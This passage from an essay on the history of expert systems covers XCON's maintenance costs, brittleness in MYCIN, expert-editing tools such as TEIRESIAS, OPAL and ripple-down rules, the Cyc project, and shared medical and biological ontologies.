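According to Bobrow and colleagues, slightly under 40 per cent of the first 2,500 or so additional rules made major refinements to the program's knowledge, and another 10 per cent made minor ones to improve its output. About 35 per cent covered more types of computer. The remaining 15 per cent extended the task to include work such as laying out cables and arranging cabinets on a floor.

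The first half of these rules fits the usual story. They refined knowledge of the existing task, and developers often learned what was missing only when the program made a mistake, so they were still eliciting knowledge even though the work was called maintenance. The other half were needed because Digital added products and expanded the task, and better interviews at the start would not have prevented that work.

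Bobrow and colleagues estimated that developing the prototype into XCON took more than 50 person-years. When Digital first tried to take over the program from Carnegie Mellon, most of the new maintenance group were engineers without expertise in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott's team had written it in. They needed about a year and a great deal of help from the university. They then had no time to maintain a second system, XSEL, which helped sales staff prepare orders, so Digital had to train more people. Its training eventually consisted of a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

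By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers were finding it increasingly hard to change. Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version might be to maintain before Digital had finished writing it, so we cannot tell from their paper whether the restructuring worked.

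A reader's comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst's recollections of the 1980s, gives one reason for the difficulty. The commenter, who had helped move XCON from the university to Digital, remembered that adding an expert's new rules would send the program into an endless loop. Developers spent hours finding the cause, fixed it, and then hit the next loop. They eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a set order, although a main attraction of rules had been that the program would choose which to apply. This is one person's memory from decades later, but it fits the published account of a program that kept working while becoming harder to change. It also shows how a rule can be clear to the expert and still break the knowledge base.

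Digital kept paying for XCON because it was worth the money. Bobrow and colleagues reported that it configured more than 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than before. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year, while a course text from the University of Auckland gives Digital's own figure as about $40 million. These figures may cover different years or count different things, and neither is an independent audit. By the end of the decade, XCON was part of a group of configuration systems. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, by members of Digital's team, describes the history of these systems.

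Maintenance made XCON expensive but did not stop it, though a company with less to gain might well have given up. Smaller systems in steadier domains were easier to maintain. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that typical British projects took three months to two years of one person's work, not counting maintenance. Updating them was a serious responsibility, but much less trouble than maintaining large COBOL programs, then a standard language for business software.

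Many builders had not planned for maintenance. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, recalls that they expected a thorough initial analysis to produce a complete model. Researchers developed ripple-down rules, a method of correcting a knowledge base case by case, because that expectation proved wrong.

### Failure outside the intended scope

An expert system is brittle if it performs well on the cases its builders had in mind but badly on slightly different ones, with no sign that anything has changed. Bobrow and colleagues trace this brittleness to the way most expert systems represented knowledge, using rules that were specialised for one task and often did not state the conditions under which they held.

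John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1984 that if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before then. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, so replacing the fluid is urgent. MYCIN's rules left out a model of the disease, and nothing in them indicated that this case needed one.

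The same former Digital worker reported similar failures in the 1990s in expert systems that diagnosed computer network faults, which gave absurd answers to problems slightly outside their knowledge base. He worked for a competitor, but the complaint was common.

Companies could limit the damage by controlling who used a program. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins describe CORPS, which British Gas built to predict corrosion in the tubing of gas wells. When information was missing, the program assumed the worst case. British Gas had the corrosion expert run it instead of the teams who designed the wells, because he understood the limits of its model and could adjust an answer before passing it on. A job that had taken him half a day now took a few minutes.

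This arrangement saves the expert's time but does not replace the expert. Many companies wanted to use expert systems in places where they had no specialist, and users there might not notice when a case was outside the program's scope. Brittleness therefore limited how companies could safely use expert systems, even when the programs worked. It is harder to say how many projects brittleness ended, because the examples do not come from a systematic count.

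### Other software and lost sponsors

An expert system also had to work with a company's existing computer systems. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the heaviest users of shells, which are inference engines sold without a knowledge base, mainly wanted better ways to connect them to other programs and handle data. Digital had to reimplement the language XCON was written in because the original implementation was too slow for production.

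Schlumberger had a similar experience with the Dipmeter Advisor, which helped interpret measurements from oil wells. Its 1980 prototype combined a program in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, with a larger one in Fortran. The prototype was too slow and unwieldy to use, and the company did not finish a new version until 1983. As Bobrow and colleagues point out, a system that slows an expert down is worse than none. Integration caused delay and expense at both companies, though both overcame it.

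Losing a sponsor more often ended a project. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that projects tended to decline once the local manager who backed them changed jobs, and that this was the chief reason some large developments failed. Digital nearly cancelled XCON three times, which Bobrow and colleagues blamed on the name "expert system". They argued that it led people to expect a finished expert, while the prototype still made mistakes, as any new employee would. Researchers had also noticed the inflated expectations. At a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale, who was not involved with XCON, described deep unease among established AI researchers in the middle of the commercial boom.

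The most direct evidence on why companies abandoned finished systems comes from T. Grandon Gill's *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995), which followed up commercial systems built in the early and mid-1980s. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. The abandoned systems had not generally missed their technical or economic targets. Gill put more weight on users who did not accept the system, developers who left, a difficult move from development to maintenance, and changes in the company's priorities.

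Gill's study is good evidence about what ends a working expert system, but it is a poor test of whether the bottleneck prevents one from being built. A system could enter his sample only if someone had already obtained enough knowledge to build it, so projects that failed because the expert could not explain the work would mostly be missing.

The managerial causes also overlap with the technical ones. If a knowledge base is hard to understand, the project may end when the person who wrote it leaves. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the average team had only two or three members, sometimes including the expert. Digital could spend a year learning to maintain XCON with a university's help, but most companies had no comparable source of help.

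### Which stages does the evidence implicate?

The evidence that expert systems stalled is strongest for the maintenance stage, at least for large knowledge bases in domains that change quickly. Most of the detailed evidence comes from XCON, but Gill found problems with the move to maintenance across many systems, and *AI memories* puts debugging and maintaining rules first among the technical reasons for the industry's failure. The favourable reports from Britain do not contradict this because they concern much smaller programs.

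Organising the knowledge is the next most likely cause. The British developers explicitly named it as a problem, MYCIN's builders had found it the hardest part, and it caused trouble even where the knowledge was already written down. The evidence is moderate, since it consists mainly of developers' own judgements. Poor initial organisation also hampers maintenance by making every later change harder. Digital's decision to rewrite XCON in a new language suggests that editing individual rules was no longer enough.

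Encoding seems less to blame. Engineers could write and run a new rule within minutes, although sorting out its effects on other rules could take hours, as in XCON.

Validation is harder to judge because many companies did little of it. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins could not establish how companies normally checked that an application was fit for use, and supposed that fitness was often a matter of opinion. Audits before general release were unusual. Brittleness is partly a validation failure, since nobody had found out where the rules stopped being reliable. However, a company that did not look for such failures would have had few to report in a survey.

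The evidence does not support the claim that difficulty getting knowledge from experts generally stopped expert systems, though it does show that experts remembered much more when they could correct a running program. But the successful systems handled narrow tasks that companies had often chosen because the knowledge was easy to get, and d'Agapeyeff noted that users would readily forgive an occasional honest mistake. Someone who needs a safety proof for a particular hospital or power grid has neither advantage. The engineer has to model that system even if its specialists are hard to interview, and one mistake can matter as much as the slow valve did for the tank.

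## When could experts build and maintain a knowledge base themselves?

At Digital, an expert's correction to XCON reached the program only through specially trained maintainers. If experts could enter corrections themselves, a company would need far fewer maintainers, and no intermediary could misunderstand the expert. Researchers had been trying to make this possible since the mid-1970s. Physicians never used the first well-known tool, but pathologists later wrote thousands of rules with hardly any help from programmers. Much of the difference came from how far someone else had organised the domain before the expert started work.

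### TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS at Stanford so that physicians could correct MYCIN without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) shows a session in which MYCIN has named two bacteria as likely causes of an infection. The expert rejects one of them, *Pseudomonas*, and TEIRESIAS finds the rule that produced it. That rule applies only when MYCIN has not identified the organism's broader group. The expert replies that MYCIN should have identified the group as the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS displays the two existing rules that could have led to this conclusion. The expert agrees that neither fits the patient, so a rule must be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts the expert to supply it.

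This request is much easier to answer than "tell me about bloodstream infections". The expert only has to give a reason for placing this organism in this family, for a patient whose details are on the screen. Davis thought the narrow focus would help experts state rules they had never put into words.

The expert then types a rule with two conditions, which TEIRESIAS misreads as four. One of the spurious conditions is that the patient caught the infection in hospital, which the program inferred from the word "infection". The expert notices the errors and removes them. The session was real, but Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule from MYCIN, so he knew in advance that the missing knowledge would fit MYCIN's rule language.

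The physicians never used TEIRESIAS. Nwana and colleagues say this was largely because a user had to understand how the program represented its knowledge and what the inference procedure would do with a new rule. Davis had assumed that MYCIN's inference procedure was sound and that physicians could learn to think in its terms. He wrongly believed that a sample rule and a brief explanation of a few ideas, such as certainty factors, would be enough.

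Other tools followed. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had built about twenty, most of them meant to make the knowledge engineer unnecessary, but none had replaced the people who helped specialists build and maintain production-quality systems (Musen, 1989, *Automated Support for Building and Extending Expert Models*).

### OPAL and Protégé

Musen's explanation was that the tools combined two jobs, one much harder than the other. The harder job is to model the task, which means deciding what the program will do and what kinds of things it will reason about. The easier one is to add details to that model. A physician who can't describe how he diagnoses infections may still find it easy to say how bacterial meningitis differs from fungal meningitis. Experts who tried a tool called KNACK without an engineer got stuck on modeling the task, but had much less difficulty adding details to models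 that engineers had helped to build.

OPAL, which Musen's group at Stanford made for an expert system called ONCOCIN, gave experts only the second job. ONCOCIN advised physicians on treating cancer patients according to detailed written plans. The engineers built the general facts about such plans into OPAL: a patient receives groups of drugs, each drug has a dose, and a poor laboratory result can reduce the dose, delay the treatment or stop it. A cancer specialist filled in forms and chose from menus. On one form, the physician could choose what should happen to a drug if the patient's bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, rose above 2.0 milligrams per decilitre. The physician set the order of treatments by assembling a flowchart from icons. OPAL then translated all this into a knowledge base for ONCOCIN.

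In 1986, physicians entered 36 treatment plans, each in a few hours or days. Engineers and specialists working together had typically needed several weeks for each plan. These figures come from the group that built the tool, and they do not show whether the plans contained mistakes. Still, the tool was a large improvement on TEIRESIAS, which its intended users did not use.

OPAL took 3.5 person-years, or about 180 person-weeks, to build before anyone could enter a plan. Assuming for illustration that each plan saved four person-weeks, the tool would have saved as much work as it took to build after about 45 plans. Because of this initial work, Musen thought such tools made sense only where people needed many similar knowledge bases.

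The forms also limited what physicians could express. They could enter a new drug or a new combination of drugs in OPAL, but not a new type of concept. This seldom mattered, because cancer treatment was highly standardised and the forms used words as physicians already understood them. But when the developers needed to change the underlying model, they had to alter program code throughout OPAL. Musen called building these tools "another kind of bottleneck".

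He designed Protégé to widen it. A knowledge engineer described a type of task in Protégé, and the program generated a tool like OPAL for specialists to use. Recreating OPAL's functions this way took only a few days, as did making a tool for high blood pressure treatment plans. Engineers and specialists still had to work out the description together using the ordinary techniques, but Protégé gave them a convenient way to record what they decided.

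The first version also assumed that every task involved starting with an outline plan and filling in the details. Gennari, Musen and colleagues describe in *The Evolution of Protégé* how later versions dropped this assumption and used ontologies to generate the forms. By the release of Protégé-2000, the software had become a general environment for building knowledge bases, with a much wider range than OPAL, and hundreds of individuals and research groups had used it. But OPAL had been easy for physicians to use partly because it could do only one thing, while each new use of Protégé needed someone to organise the domain first.

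### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney started from a maintenance problem. Their expert system Garvan ES-1, in use from 1984, added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners interpret hormone tests. Menzies reports that its rules began as simple statements and became long and confusing. XCON had grown partly because Digital kept adding products, but a similar change can't explain the problems with Garvan ES-1. The laboratory equipment that supplied its data did not change during the project, yet after years of maintenance the developers were still finding major errors in their understanding.

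Compton noticed that the pathologists, when asked about a recommendation, pointed to features of the report that justified it rather than explaining how they had reached it. Their justification depended on which alternative they were arguing against. With ripple-down rules, experts only need to give this kind of justification. When the program gets a real case wrong, the expert corrects it and names a feature that sets the case apart, and the program adds an exception where its reasoning went wrong.

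Richards illustrates the method with animals. The knowledge base starts with one default rule, which always applies and gives no conclusion. Richards then considers three animals, one at a time.

| Case | Program's answer | Expert's answer | Rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Croaks, breeds in water | none | frog | Rule 1: IF it croaks THEN frog |
| 2. Growls, has black spots, suckles its young | none | leopard | Rule 2, tried only if rule 1 fails: IF it has black spots THEN leopard |
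| 3. Croaks, has black spots and short back legs, breeds in water | frog | toad | Rule 3, an exception to rule 1: IF it has short back legs THEN toad |

When the expert added rule 1, the program stored the first animal with it as the rule's cornerstone case. The third animal croaks, so rule 1 fires and the program wrongly calls it a frog. The program can now show the expert that, unlike the stored frog, the new animal has short back legs and black spots. The expert picks the legs, and the program attaches rule 3 underneath rule 1.

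Rule 1 is unchanged. The system will now classify a croaking animal with short back legs as a toad, and any other croaking animal as a frog. The stored frog keeps its classification because the expert had to choose a feature that it lacks. The leopard keeps its classification too, because it fails rule 1 and so never reaches the exception. An expert can therefore add rule 3 without knowing that rule 2 exists. Single rules could also be added to MYCIN and XCON, but someone then had to check whether the new rule had interfered with the others.

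The guarantee covers only the stored cases. If the expert had picked black spots instead, the correction would have worked equally well on the three animals in the table, but it would misclassify the next spotted frog as a toad. The expert would then have to add an exception to the exception. This doesn't seem to go on for long. Richards cites studies and simulations in which experts usually reached a precise enough rule after two or three cases.

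A laboratory report often needs several comments, so later systems let more than one rule give a conclusion. This reduces the number of rules needed but can increase the number of corrections. If one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies, a toad that croaks and eats flies triggers both rules, and each needs an exception. Commercial versions let the expert make the first correction and then copy it wherever else it is needed.

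### Use in pathology laboratories

The first system in routine use, PEIRS, ran at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to Compton's book on the method, says that a doctor training in chemical pathology built its roughly 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before the laboratory began using it. The laboratory issued some 500 reports a day. PEIRS wrote comments for about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked the comments. The method avoided the maintenance problems of earlier systems, but PEIRS still depended on other software, as they had. Its use ended when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases or receive its comments.

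Members of the group had meanwhile founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method to laboratories. Experts at one laboratory built more than 16,000 rules over 29 months, while the system processed six million cases. Richards reports that they spent 323 hours adding rules, although the figure in the original 2006 study is 353. Either way, they averaged less than a minute and a half per rule.

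A longer record follows one knowledge base of 3,000 rules for eight years. The pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten or fewer in each later year, which is at most about two minutes a rule. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, by Compton, Peters and colleagues, analyses the company's activity logs, which also show experts adding rules for years. They added rules quickly however large or old the knowledge base had become, whereas XCON's maintainers had found that adding rules took longer as the system grew.

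The minute or two it takes to add a rule covers only selecting the feature. By then the pathologist has already read the report as part of his job and seen what is wrong with the comment. The figure also excludes connecting the software to the laboratory's information system, which is a major issue in every installation. An engineer usually helps at the beginning to settle what the cases contain, prepare the data and train the expert, and the company's staff sometimes write a starting set of rules.

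Comparing the two on time alone would also be unfair, because XCON's task was much less suited to separate corrections than the pathologists' task. Many of XCON's rules depended on the stage that earlier rules had reached in laying out a computer, whereas a comment about a patient's thyroid can usually stand whether or not the report also has a comment about cholesterol.

The laboratories came to trust the programs with a large share of their reports. According to Beamtree (2023), which sells the software as RippleDown, 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories processed 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011. The laboratories released 85.4 per cent of them without a pathologist checking them individually. This vendor's figure measures how often the pathologists' own settings let a report through, so a wrong comment that nobody looked at would count as a success. The better evidence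 is that pathologists kept using the systems and adding to them. According to the appendix, laboratories now use more than 800 knowledge bases that their own staff developed. The appendix's figures come mostly from the company, and it notes that Compton owns a small share of the company.

A comparison outside medicine gives better evidence about accuracy. Researchers at IBM compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two statistical methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from across India. The appendix suggests that the people writing rules drew on their understanding of what an address should look like, while the statistical methods had only the examples. If so, an expert who corrects cases can add knowledge that the cases don't contain.

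### Where ripple-down rules run into trouble

A knowledge base that improves through corrections needs somebody to notice its mistakes. In the animal example, the program would classify a raven as a frog because ravens croak. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, tried to catch such cases with a simple warning. The program compares each new case with the earlier ones that satisfied the same sequence of rules, and gives a warning if any value lies outside their range. A record of the raven's feathers would trigger the warning, provided that someone had included feathers among the features. Richards describes a related experiment in which the warnings needed filters, for instance to stop the program from checking a male patient's ovulation.

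Attempts to make the rules more expressive brought back some of the old difficulties. In one version, an expert could define a concept such as "mammal" with its own set of rules and then use it as a condition elsewhere. This let experts reuse knowledge, but changing one concept could alter the meaning of others, and the designers acknowledged that keeping the whole consistent was a problem. Another version, for a computer company's call centre, let several people edit rules and cases directly. After an hour's training and seven hours of entering knowledge, staff had covered about 15 per cent of the centre's 5,000 daily cases. They also seemed to need more help from an engineer than users of the simpler method, and nobody had tested whether the system would stay manageable as it grew.

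Complicated answers cause difficulty even if the rules stay simple. Erudine, a British firm, appears to have used the method to replace old business software. An analyst looked at what the old program did with each case and wrote rules to reproduce it. Some outputs were so intricate that constructing the right answer was a major task, as well as finding the feature that justified it. The firm reportedly failed because large customers did not pay their bills, and the appendix presents the technical problem only as a possible further cause.

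Richards found in 2009 that ripple-down rules were used mostly in Australia. Companies in Korea took them up later, but in all but one of the industrial applications listed in the appendix, someone who had already worked with the method had promoted it. This may be because the method suits fewer tasks than its supporters think, or just because people find it hard to believe in until they have tried it.

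### Textbook science

The pathologists each wrote rules for a familiar kind of judgement. Two more ambitious American programmes of the 2000s tried to turn textbook science into knowledge bases that could answer new questions.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran one of them, called Rapid Knowledge Formation. Biologists entered material from a cell biology textbook using tools from two competing teams, one led by the research institute SRI International and the other from Cycorp, the company behind the large commonsense knowledge base Cyc. With SRI's tool, a biologist diagrammed a process by combining general concepts, such as entering or attaching, from a library. Knowledge engineers had written the library and defined what each concept implied, so the biologists were again extending an existing model.

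Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began the other programme, Project Halo, with a pilot in which AI specialists rather than scientists did the encoding. Three teams each encoded 70 pages of an advanced secondary-school chemistry syllabus. Their programs then answered unseen examination questions and explained the answers. Vulcan reported in 2004 that the programs had done about as well as the median human candidate. The encoding cost around $10,000 a page.

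That cost is striking because the chemistry was already printed in a beginners' textbook, so nobody had to extract it from a reluctant expert. Most of the effort must have gone into organising, encoding and testing it, as with the programs for applying legislation. In the next phase, Vulcan had physicists, chemists and biologists enter the knowledge themselves through a system called AURA, which also supplied a library of prepared concepts. Other people then asked the system questions, which they had to phrase in simplified English. Even with explicit knowledge and purpose-built tools, somebody had to decide in advance which concepts the scientists and the questioners could use.

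### What a formal world model could keep

OPAL and the pathology systems each did a narrow job and gave the expert an already settled vocabulary. The pathologists also saw the program's mistakes on real cases every day and could correct one without disturbing the rest of the program. TEIRESIAS had offered feedback on real cases too, so feedback alone was evidently not enough.

Experts can still use a settled vocabulary with a formal world model if engineers write the equations and leave blanks for the experts to fill in. For the tank in the earlier example, a form could have one blank for how much water the open valve lets in each minute and another for how long water keeps flowing after the valve is told to shut. A plant engineer could fill in both without reading an equation. But the form will include the second blank only if somebody has already realised that valves can close slowly. OPAL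 had the same weakness, and a more patient interviewer, whether a person or a language model, would not remove it by going through the same form.

Keeping the job narrow is harder. Experts who built a pathology knowledge base could ignore anything that made no difference to a comment. Someone who wants to prove that a tank won't overflow must account for everything that could put water in it, including a leaking roof that has nothing to do with the control program. The required scope depends on what the proof must guarantee, and an expert can't reduce it by choosing easier cases.

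Real cases would provide feedback on ordinary events. If the plant logged the water level, the slow valve would show up the first time it shut, because the level would rise when, according to the model, it could not. A valve that jams once in twenty years would not show up in the log until it jammed. The first sign that the model was wrong about the jam might then be a flood, whereas the pathologist could stop a wrong comment before it reached a doctor.

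Local correction survives only in part. Suppose the plant engineer reports that water flows for two minutes after the order to shut. Changing the model takes a moment:

*x*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *x*ₜ + 5 max(*u*ₜ, *u*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ₋₂)

The term after the 5 is 1 if the computer has ordered the valve open in any of the last three minutes, and 0 otherwise. The old proof no longer works, since a tank at 90 litres can now reach 105, so the controller has to stop filling sooner. Suppose it orders the valve open only at 85 litres or below, and the tank starts no higher than that. The last minute in which it orders the valve open then brings the level to at most 90, and the two minutes of delay bring it to at most 100. One correct remark about the valve therefore required changes to an equation, a proof and the controller.

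Unlike in the pathologists' case, it matters here whether a correction makes the model allow more behaviour or less. This one allowed more, which can break a proof but cannot make a true model false. A correction that rules behaviour out, such as "the valve never sticks", leaves every existing proof intact, but it may be wrong, and a program that checks proofs would not detect the error. Experts could therefore make corrections that allow more behaviour fairly safely themselves, with a computer rerunning the proof each time, though they would still need someone who understood the controller when the proof failed. Corrections that rule behaviour out would need evidence from the plant before anyone relied on them.

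## What happened when formal knowledge had to be large and shared?

A pathologist using ripple-down rules could correct a comment without asking anyone outside the laboratory what a term meant. A model of a hospital or a power grid, however, needs knowledge from many kinds of specialist, and several programs may have to use it. Those programs can use it only if they share definitions, which a common ontology supplies.

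MYCIN had an ontology too, but only MYCIN's own rules depended on it. If its builders disliked a definition, they could change it and repair the rules themselves. Once a second hospital, an insurer and a research database rely on the same definition, changing it can break programs written by people the modeller has never met.

### What does "heart disease" name?

Suppose a group of hospitals wants an entry for "heart disease" in a shared ontology. They could treat it as a finding, something a clinician concluded on a certain date. This suits a medical record, which has to show who made a diagnosis and whether anyone withdrew it. But an epidemiologist who asks how many people have undiagnosed heart disease will always get zero, because the entry covers only disease that a clinician has diagnosed.

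The hospitals could instead define heart disease as a state of the patient's body, which exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. The epidemiologist's question then makes sense, and two doctors' diagnoses of the same patient no longer count as two diseases. But the medical record becomes harder to model, because it contains entries such as "suspected heart disease" and "mother had heart disease". A program that reads every entry as a state of the patient's body will misinterpret both.

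A researcher testing a drug that slows the narrowing of arteries would prefer to define the disease as a process with stages and a rate. That definition is awkward for a patient whose arteries have stopped narrowing but whose heart muscle is already scarred.

An ontology can include all three as separate concepts and state how they are related. Everyone who enters data must then do the work of choosing the right one, while the extra precision helps the people who analyse the data. Old records that just have "heart disease" don't show which one the writer meant.

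### Cyc

Cyc was the largest attempt at a shared knowledge base. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought expert systems were brittle and expensive because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out. According to Stanford Magazine, he moved to Texas in 1984 to join MCC, a research consortium that American technology companies had formed because they feared Japanese competition. MCC supported Cyc until the project became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1994.

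In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out a ten-year plan. The team would first encode about 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind. A larger staff would then cover the rest of a 30,000-article desk encyclopedia, mostly by copying the entry for something similar and editing it. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the plan allowed a day for each paragraph. That makes 30,000 working days, or about 150 person-years. The team would also add whatever common sense an article took for granted. At the time, each article required dozens of new common-sense concepts, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that the rate would fall to one for every ten articles.

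Even short sentences raised problems of organisation. An article might mention that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. The wings could be short in centimetres, short for a water bird, or small compared with the rest of the grebe. Lenat and colleagues distinguished six readings and gave each its own relation in the language. Someone who understood English could supply the fact, but would need to know Cyc's ontology to choose the right relation for it.

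The work shifted towards what encyclopedias leave out. For example, a person has to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). To find such facts, Cyc's staff looked at what writers expected readers to work out. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows the head belongs to the horse. An ontologist would record that horses have heads and barns don't, then look for the most general version that was still normally true, such as "animals have heads".

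### Contradictions and speed

A knowledge base of this size will contain contradictory statements. Cyc's builders gave up on making the whole consistent and divided it into contexts, also called microtheories. Lenat and Marcus give the example of the Jedi in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023): Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one. When a new assertion conflicted with an old one, software alerted the ontologist, who might find that the two were true in different years and move them to separate contexts. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

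Contexts let people add knowledge without settling every disagreement first, but somebody still had to decide which context each statement belonged in. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work lacked coherence. The need to make these decisions may have contributed.

The builders also wanted a language that could express anything people say, including statements about what one person hopes another believes. Cyc's language, a higher-order logic, can do this, but general reasoning in it is extremely slow. So they added more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each fast on one type of problem, and kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the theorem prover and run out of time. The team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes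 ran a little faster.

### Did Cyc fail?

Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of effort, and probably twice that effort. Lenat and Marcus put the actual effort at 2,000 person-years over four decades, so his estimate of the labour was good. They count tens of millions of assertions, a hundred or more times his minimum. Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million. Spending in the earlier years is less certain. Cycorp says $100 million went into research in the first decade, but another figure for the total by 2002 is only $60 million.

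The number of assertions is a poor measure of what Cyc contained. Lenat's team once estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes to write and test. At that rate, 2,000 person-years would yield about 2.4 million rules, roughly a tenth of Cyc's assertions. Either the work became about ten times faster or most of the later assertions were much simpler.

Cycorp sold specialised applications to companies and government agencies. One project was with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group. Researchers had found statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, but many of the links were coincidental. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as a mutation that affects a protein, which eventually interferes with bone. These chains also predicted other signs, which the researchers could look for in patients' records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years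 Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a financial application that flagged possible insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

According to the same article, each Cyc application still began with interviews of subject-matter experts, thirty years after the project set out to widen the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Lenat said in 2019 that one Cleveland Clinic project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that Cyc already had 95 per cent of the assertions it used to answer queries. If so, the shared knowledge saved work. Nobody outside the company has checked the 95 per cent figure, and it doesn't show whether an ordinary medical database would have done as well. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, thought that the applications relied heavily on programs hand-written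 for particular customers.

The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, much more sympathetic to its approach, wrote in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what it had achieved, because Cycorp had published so little and no systematic evaluation existed. In a 2023 paper, Marcus and Lenat defended Cyc as a model for trustworthy AI. They described how it works and conceded that its knowledge, language skills and speed were often not good enough, but they gave no benchmark results that would answer the earlier complaint.

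Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world. Lenat was probably right about that, but he also believed that people had to enter the first large stock of it by hand, and language models have since acquired a wide range of everyday knowledge from text. Cyc still has the advantage of listing its premises and showing, for every conclusion, the steps and the source of each fact. It had some success as a business and as a technique for very large knowledge bases, but it failed at what Lenat set out to do in 1985. It never became a common foundation for other people's programs and never reached the point where it could learn mostly by reading.

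### Gene Ontology, GALEN and SNOMED CT

Biology and medicine produced ontologies that many organisations did adopt. They differ in how much they try to express.

| | Gene Ontology | GALEN | SNOMED CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1998 | 1992 | 2002, from two older vocabularies |
| Describes | what genes' products do, and where in the cell | medical concepts, especially surgical procedures | the contents of patients' records |
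| Logic | at first, just "is a" and "part of" | rich | limited, so that computers can process it quickly |
| Upkeep | paid curators at biological databases | a series of European research projects | an international body that member countries fund |
| Uptake | standard in genetics | little direct use in hospitals | required for some records in the US and England |

The Gene Ontology began when the groups running databases for fruit flies, mice and yeast wanted to describe genes in the same terms. Curators read papers and attach terms to genes. If a gene has a specific term, it automatically gets all the more general terms above it.

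This caused trouble even with two relations. Flies use a substance called chitin in their outer skin, so the ontology placed "chitin metabolism" under the making of skin. Yeast uses chitin in its cell wall, so once curators attached the term to yeast genes, the ontology implied that yeast makes skin. The editors split the term in two. Neither group of biologists had been wrong, but each group's natural arrangement produced nonsense for the other.

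Biologists mostly use the Gene Ontology for statistics. Suppose 100 of an organism's 20,000 genes are labeled "cell division", and an experiment changes the activity of 200 genes. By chance, about one of those 200 should have that label. If 15 do, the experiment has probably affected cell division. A few wrong labels or a vague definition would hardly alter this result. In the early 2000s, the philosopher Barry Smith and his colleagues complained that the ontology used "part of" in several senses. Their complaint was reasonable, and the editors later added more relations and stricter definitions, but biologists were already using the ontology by then.

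GALEN's designers, led by Alan Rector at the University of Manchester, were much more ambitious. They wanted a computer to build medical terms from parts instead of listing every term, so that "fracture of the left thigh bone" would combine a type of injury, a bone and a side. Rules stated which combinations made sense, and a reasoning program worked out where each new term belonged. GALEN helped with a French classification of surgical procedures, but few hospitals used it directly. Its full version became a standard test for reasoning software, and no program could sort all its concepts into a hierarchy until 2009.

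SNOMED CT, which has more than 300,000 concepts, also builds terms from parts. Its logic is simpler and leaves out "not" and "or", so a computer can sort the whole vocabulary quickly. "No heart disease" and "mother had heart disease" need special treatment, so SNOMED CT puts them in a separate branch from the diseases themselves.

Three cases are too few to show that simple ontologies spread and rich ones don't, and these three differ in other ways. SNOMED CT is more complicated than the Gene Ontology and spread partly because governments required it. The Gene Ontology had steady public funding, and the people who wrote its gene descriptions were often close colleagues of those who used them. GALEN had neither a government mandate nor steady funding. Its rich logic certainly made it slower to compute with and harder to learn, but we can't tell from its history how it would have fared with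 permanent staff and a legal mandate.

### How consistently do people use a shared ontology?

Michael Chiang and colleagues tested SNOMED CT in 2006 by asking three physicians to code 242 concepts from published descriptions of eye patients. All three chose the same code 44 per cent of the time with one search program and 53 per cent with another. When the same physician coded the same concept with both programs, the two codes differed up to 55 per cent of the time. Professional coders may not do much better. In 2007 James Andrews and colleagues sent 319 items from medical research forms to three commercial coding firms and found little agreement, even when they defined agreement loosely.

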